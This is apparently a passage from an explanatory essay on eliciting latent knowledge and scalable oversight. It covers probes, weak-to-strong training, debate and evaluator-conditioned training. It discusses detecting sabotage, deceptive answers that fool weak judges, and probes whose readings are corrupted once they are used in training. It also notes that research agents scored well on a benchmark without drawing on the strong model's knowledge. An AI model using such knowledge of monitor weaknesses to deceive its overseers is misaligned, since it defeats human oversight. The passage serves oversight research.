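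Detecting sabotage raises a further problem because most of the examples will be harmless. In a test with sequences of computer commands, at least 99 per cent of the training examples were safe. Each method's score was how often it ranked a random malicious sequence above a random safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. With the larger of two models, a probe trained on simple labelled statements about which number is bigger scored 0.87, and no other method passed 0.75. Human answers to easy questions therefore helped more here than avoiding human answers, although the same probe scored only 0.67 with the smaller model.

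Combining methods helped in some cases but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues worry most that a method could keep sorting statements by the wrong feature without anyone noticing, because developers would want to use unsupervised elicitation where they have no answers to check against.

### Strong models with weak supervisors

Weak-to-strong generalisation keeps the human labels and relies on the model to see past the errors in them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argued that a capable model already understands most of the tasks that matter, so flawed labels may be enough to show it which task people mean. They replaced the human supervisor with a small model and trained a large one on its labels. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

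PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct labels. If the weak supervisor scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling 90, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the training also rewarded confidence in its own answers. Results were much poorer for predicting which chat replies people prefer.

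The substitution makes the problem easier in one important way. GPT-4's training gave it little reason to learn a small model's errors, whereas a future model will be able to predict human errors very well. This difference, which Burns and colleagues acknowledge, removes much of the human simulator's advantage, so the experiment provides little evidence about the failure that ELK describes. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), finds that the main limits are the weak supervisor's quality and training the student so long that it fits the supervisor's mistakes.

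Debate can improve the supervisor before the student learns from it. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) had two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model argue for opposite answers over three turns. Four 7-billion-parameter models learned to answer using the transcripts, and their averaged verdicts became the labels for training the larger model. On science questions, this raised the PGR from 44 to 76 per cent, but the gap was small. The weak model alone scored 90.0, the student 92.6 and the ceiling 93.4. On a test of which reply people prefer, the method recovered 70 per cent of a gap that ran only from 48.8 to 50.8. That percentage means very little, because guessing would score about 50.

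By 2026, AI agents were doing this research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two people spent a week tuning four older methods, including unsupervised elicitation, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five more days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost of the agents' work at about $18,000. One of the agents' methods, which used CCS to decide which weak labels to trust, scored 0.93.

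The agents had help that a real overseer would lack. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a program that had the right answers and returned a score. They also found ways to score well without drawing on the strong model's knowledge. In mathematics, for instance, the most frequent answer was often correct. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, it made no measurable difference. The results show how quickly agents can improve a method when someone can score it, but nobody can do that scoring in the hard cases of ELK.

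### Asking for a better evaluator

Another approach is to tell the model how good its evaluator is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) label each training example with a description of who will judge the answer. After training, they give the model a label describing a better evaluator than any described in training. They hope the model will attribute the flaws in its rewards to the evaluators in the labels, and keep those flaws out of its answers when the label describes an evaluator without them.

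In the first experiment, a Llama model learned from political articles written from four openly partisan viewpoints, each with a matching label. With a new label, "UNBIASED", it treated opposing positions even-handedly 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent without labels and 49.4 per cent with shuffled ones. Before this training, the model scored 82.0 per cent, though it refused to answer more often. So the labels undid only part of the damage from the biased articles.

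In the second, a user proposed an answer to a sum such as 3 + 4, and a Qwen model said whether it was right. Correcting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and agreeing with it earned s points, where s varied from 0.5 to 1.5. The label gave the evaluator's "suggestibility" as a percentage. When the researchers set the label to 0 per cent after training, the model agreed with 21.6 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without labels. In three of the nine runs, the method failed to overcome the model's original tendency to agree.

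This test is easier than it looks. Half the time, s was below 1 and honesty already earned more than agreement, so the model only had to extend a pattern it had seen in training. In the vault, no available evaluator would reward the truth about the transistor attack. Developers might label examples "one camera", "three cameras" and "a guard in the room", then ask for the answer that would satisfy an evaluator nobody can fool. The model could respond with the truth or, as the organisers of the ELK prize warned of a similar plan, with what a slightly more careful guard would conclude. Harris and colleagues think a model will take such an imaginary standard seriously to some extent, but they are uncertain.

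### What people still decide

All these methods reduce the need for human answers, but people still choose the questions, their wording and the concept being labelled. "Helpful, harmless, and honest" is a human description, and ICM found labels that fitted the model's interpretation of it. CCS by itself can't determine which end of its scale means "true". Its inventors suggested a way to settle this without labels, but in their evaluation they used whichever direction gave the higher accuracy against the labels.

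Testing these methods also depends on people. In every experiment above, the researchers scored the method against answers or standards they already had. Wherever people are right, a probe that acted as a human simulator would have scored just as well. The impossibility theorem doesn't cover probes, but that doesn't show they find the truth.

The concept gap also remains. A model might have learned the physics behind the transistor attack but use it only to forecast the camera's picture, without connecting it to the sentence "something has tampered with the camera". A probe on the activations for that sentence would then find nothing. Unsupervised methods look more promising for facts that a model does connect to a human question but can't justify briefly, as with the blog posts.

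### Evidence for a judge

A fallible probe could still help a judge. Mallen and colleagues point out that a method can be useful without being more accurate than existing sources if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a judge and a probe are each right on 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they agree 58 per cent of the time, and when they agree they are right about 84 per cent of the time. If the probe only tracks what people believe, it shares the judge's errors, so its agreement adds no evidence that the judge is right.

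In the vault debate, a probe that had been accurate on cases people can check would give Bob evidence to show the judge. A person in an amplification tree could also ask for the probe's reading as one of the smaller questions and weigh it against the copies' answers.

Probes could also help developers decide which answers to debate. Mallen and colleagues trained a detector on a model's activations for easy questions in Alice's context, with no examples from Bob's. When they compared random pairs of hard questions, one from each context, the detector gave Bob's the higher anomaly score 95 per cent of the time. Developers could send the most unusual cases to longer debates or larger trees, though an honest answer to a new kind of question might look unusual too.

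Measuring coherence might help even a judge who can't follow the work. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports a preliminary test in which a model with 0.6 billion parameters assessed answers from GPT-5, some of them deceptive. The deceptive answers fooled the small model when it judged them directly. It detected them better by measuring how much the solutions made one another more probable. However, a model skilled at deception might learn to make its deceptive answers coherent.

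Scalable oversight can also help ICM. Wen and colleagues think someone will still have to check whether a model interprets its instructions as people intended, and they suggest using scalable oversight to do so. One way would be to hold a debate over a few disputed ICM labels.

Using a probe during training can make its readings unreliable. If Alice earns more when the probe reads "true", training will favour activations that produce that reading, whether or not her answer is right. Showing the reading to the judge has a similar effect, because the judge's verdict determines her reward. Developers could keep at least one probe out of training and use it only to audit the finished model.
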